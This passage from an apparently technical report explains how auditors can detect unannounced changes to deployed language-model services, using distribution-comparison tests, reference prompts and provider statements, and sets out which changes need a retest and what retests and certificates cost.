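Providers can change a service without knowing it. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests, and 16% in the worst hour after the company changed how it balanced load across servers. The second occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third came from the compiler that translates code for the chips, and sometimes made servers drop the most likely token. The company's own evaluations had not caught the problems, and checking the model's name against a certificate would not have revealed them either, because the name stayed the same.

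#### Comparing the distributions of answers

An auditor can test whether two sets of answers come from the same system without grading any of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a method in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted reference copy and to the service, then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. If both sets come from the same system, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set.

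In a simple case, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The audited system might date a treaty to 1921 in 80% of its answers and to 1922 in the rest, while the deployed system gives each date half the time.

1. Two answers from the audited system match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
2. Two answers from the deployed system match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
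3. One answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.
4. The squared distance between the systems is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. It would be 0 if they were the same.

To find out whether chance could explain the distance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets are as far apart as the real ones.

With about ten answers per prompt, the method had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as reduced precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

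For a model whose weights are secret, the answers saved during the audit can serve as the reference for later tests. They work best for prompts that the system answers without searching, since new web pages would also change the answers. A detected difference is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the falsehood rate has risen, because most changes in wording leave the verdict the same. Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm, which reaches 46% over a year of monthly tests at the usual 5% significance level. At the 0.5% level, the chance is 6%.

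#### Substitution that a test can miss

A provider could save money by using a cheaper model for only some requests. In the treaty example, doing this for 10% of requests would shrink the difference in probabilities to a tenth and the squared distance to a hundredth, from 0.18 to 0.0018. The auditor would then need far more answers to detect the cheaper model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined such cases. Tests that used only the text of answers struggled to detect subtle changes, such as lower precision or random substitution. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services do not provide them. If a server is deterministic, auditors can also compare outputs that should be identical. Fu and colleagues cite work that detects cheaper or less precise substitutes this way.

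#### Reference prompts and statements from the provider

Sending a small set of reference prompts every day can reveal sudden changes. The auditor should include prompts on which the model is unsure, because small shifts in its probabilities show up there first. Fifty prompts a day would have missed much of Anthropic's first bug. When it affected 0.8% of requests, the chance that any of the 50 would reach a wrong server on a given day was only 33%. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so errors clustered within conversations.

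The International Network recommends comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This check helps identify a badly configured server before an audit begins, but it is too coarse to detect a rise from 2% to 3%.

The provider can see changes to its service that outsiders can only infer, so a certificate should require it to log every change to the recorded fields and regularly sign a statement that the service still matches the record. Some processors can produce part of this evidence by signing a hash of the software and weights they have loaded. Such a signature is hard to forge, but it applies to only one machine. It does not show that every request goes to that machine, or that the search index is unchanged.

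No single check is enough, so the auditor should use the provider's statement to learn about announced changes and tests of the system's answers to look for unannounced ones.

### Which changes require a new audit

How a change to the system affects its certificate should depend on how much the change could alter the falsehood rate. The evidence on decoding settings, system prompts and retrieval gives a rough idea of how much. In a partial retest, the auditor sends the original prompts to the changed system, while a full re-audit uses newly drawn prompts.

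| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| New model snapshot, including further training of the same model | Full re-audit |
| A new router, or further training of an existing one | Full re-audit |
| Search switched on or off, or a new default reasoning effort | Full re-audit |
| New languages, subjects or groups of users in the claim | Full re-audit for the added part |
| New serving software, precision or type of GPU | Partial retest |
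| New wording in the system prompt outside the permitted range | Partial retest |
| New search provider or output filter | Partial retest |
| Any change inside a permitted range | Notice only |
| More servers of a type already tested, running the same software | Notice only |
| An unannounced difference found by a check | Suspension until the provider explains it, then one of the above |

New serving software should trigger a partial retest, even though it leaves the model unchanged. Operators will object that this is unnecessary, and for most models they would be right, but an auditor cannot tell in advance which model will be the exception. The burden of a partial retest is also small compared with the damage of a false certificate.

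In an emergency, the operator should be able to make a change first and have it tested afterwards. If a system prompt has started to produce dangerous medical advice, the operator should not have to wait two weeks for an auditor before changing it. The certificate can be suspended until the change is tested.

A certificate also needs an expiry date, because correct answers change even when the system does not. Suppose that each month the correct answer to 0.5% of users' questions changes, for instance because a company appoints a new chief executive. A model without search that starts at a falsehood rate of 2% would reach almost 3% after two months. The specimen's six-month period is plausible only because that service searches the web. For a service without search, the auditor should estimate how quickly the answers to its users' questions go out of date and choose a shorter period.

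### What a retest costs

To compare two versions on separate sets of independent answers, the number needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two falsehood rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 answers per version. With the design effect of 5.5 from the running example, that becomes 21,000 answers, or ten answers to each of 2,100 prompts.

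The original 500-prompt audit is too small to serve as one side of this comparison. Its standard error is 0.46 percentage points, so even with unlimited answers to new prompts, the standard error of the difference would exceed the limit of 0.36.

Reusing the same prompts lowers the number, as it does when comparing configurations. The size of the reduction depends on whether the versions fail on the same prompts. The table assumes ten answers per prompt from each version and a ρ of 0.5.

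| Correlation between the two versions' failure rates | Prompts needed for 80% power | Power with the original 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,100 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 72% |

A minor change, such as new serving software, probably leaves the correlation high. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the auditor cannot add prompts to the comparison later, so the first audit should include enough. At the earlier prices of $20 per prompt and $1 per answer, a first audit with 600 prompts costs $18,000, compared with $15,000 for 500. Each retest then costs $6,000, not counting the work of checking that the reference answers are still correct.

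Drawing fewer answers per prompt saves money but lowers the power of such a comparison, because the randomness of individual answers matters more here than in a first audit. At a correlation of 0.8, drawing two new answers instead of ten to each of the 500 prompts reduces the power from 72% to 49%.

The changed version should keep the certificate only if its own upper limit is below the threshold. A retest that finds no significant rise is not enough, because with a power of 45% it would miss a rise to 3% about 55% of the time.

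Under that rule, a system that only just passed can fail a retest by chance. In the specimen, with an effective sample size of 909, the upper limit stays below 3% for up to 103 false answers out of 5,000, and the first audit found 100. Even if nothing had changed, random variation in the model's answers would produce 104 or more in roughly a third of retests with the same prompts. An operator who expects frequent retests should aim for a false-answer rate well below 2% or pay for a larger audit.

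Each retest also makes the prompts less useful. The provider receives them on its own servers and can guess which ones belong to the audit once the same 500 questions arrive again. If it trains on them, the falsehood rate on those prompts will fall, but users will notice no improvement. The auditor can hide the prompts among ordinary traffic and replace some of them each time. If the falsehood rate is much higher on the new prompts than on the old ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

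### Narrow and broad certificates

The specimen certificate is narrow, covering one snapshot at one reasoning effort with one system prompt. Its meaning is exact, but it may not last long. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 24 June 2026 and announced that version's replacement on 6 August. An auditor who started on 24 June and took four weeks to collect and grade the answers would have issued the certificate about two weeks before that announcement.

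A broad certificate covers more configurations from the start. Suppose an operator wants to switch between four of them and claims a rate below 3% in each. Keeping an 80% chance that all four pass can take 60% more prompts, as calculated earlier. With 800 prompts and ten answers to each in every configuration, the audit would cost $48,000, compared with $15,000 for a narrow one. A claim about the usage-weighted average would be cheaper to support.

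Paying more for a broad certificate makes it last longer only if the operator's later changes are among those the auditor tested. A new snapshot ends the broad certificate, with its four reasoning levels and system prompts, just as it ends the narrow one. A broad certificate is therefore worth paying for when the model stays the same for a long time but its settings vary, as when a company runs a model with public weights on its own servers. For a chatbot that gets a new model every few weeks, a narrow certificate for the most-used configuration is usually the better choice, with a change plan for the system prompt and the serving software.

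Even narrow certificates would be expensive for such a chatbot. A full $15,000 audit every six weeks comes to about $130,000 a year. Collecting and grading answers would also take up about two thirds of each version's time in use, but the operator can avoid this delay by giving the auditor access to each new snapshot before its release. The certificate could then start on the first day of public use, once the auditor has compared answers from the released system with those from the test.
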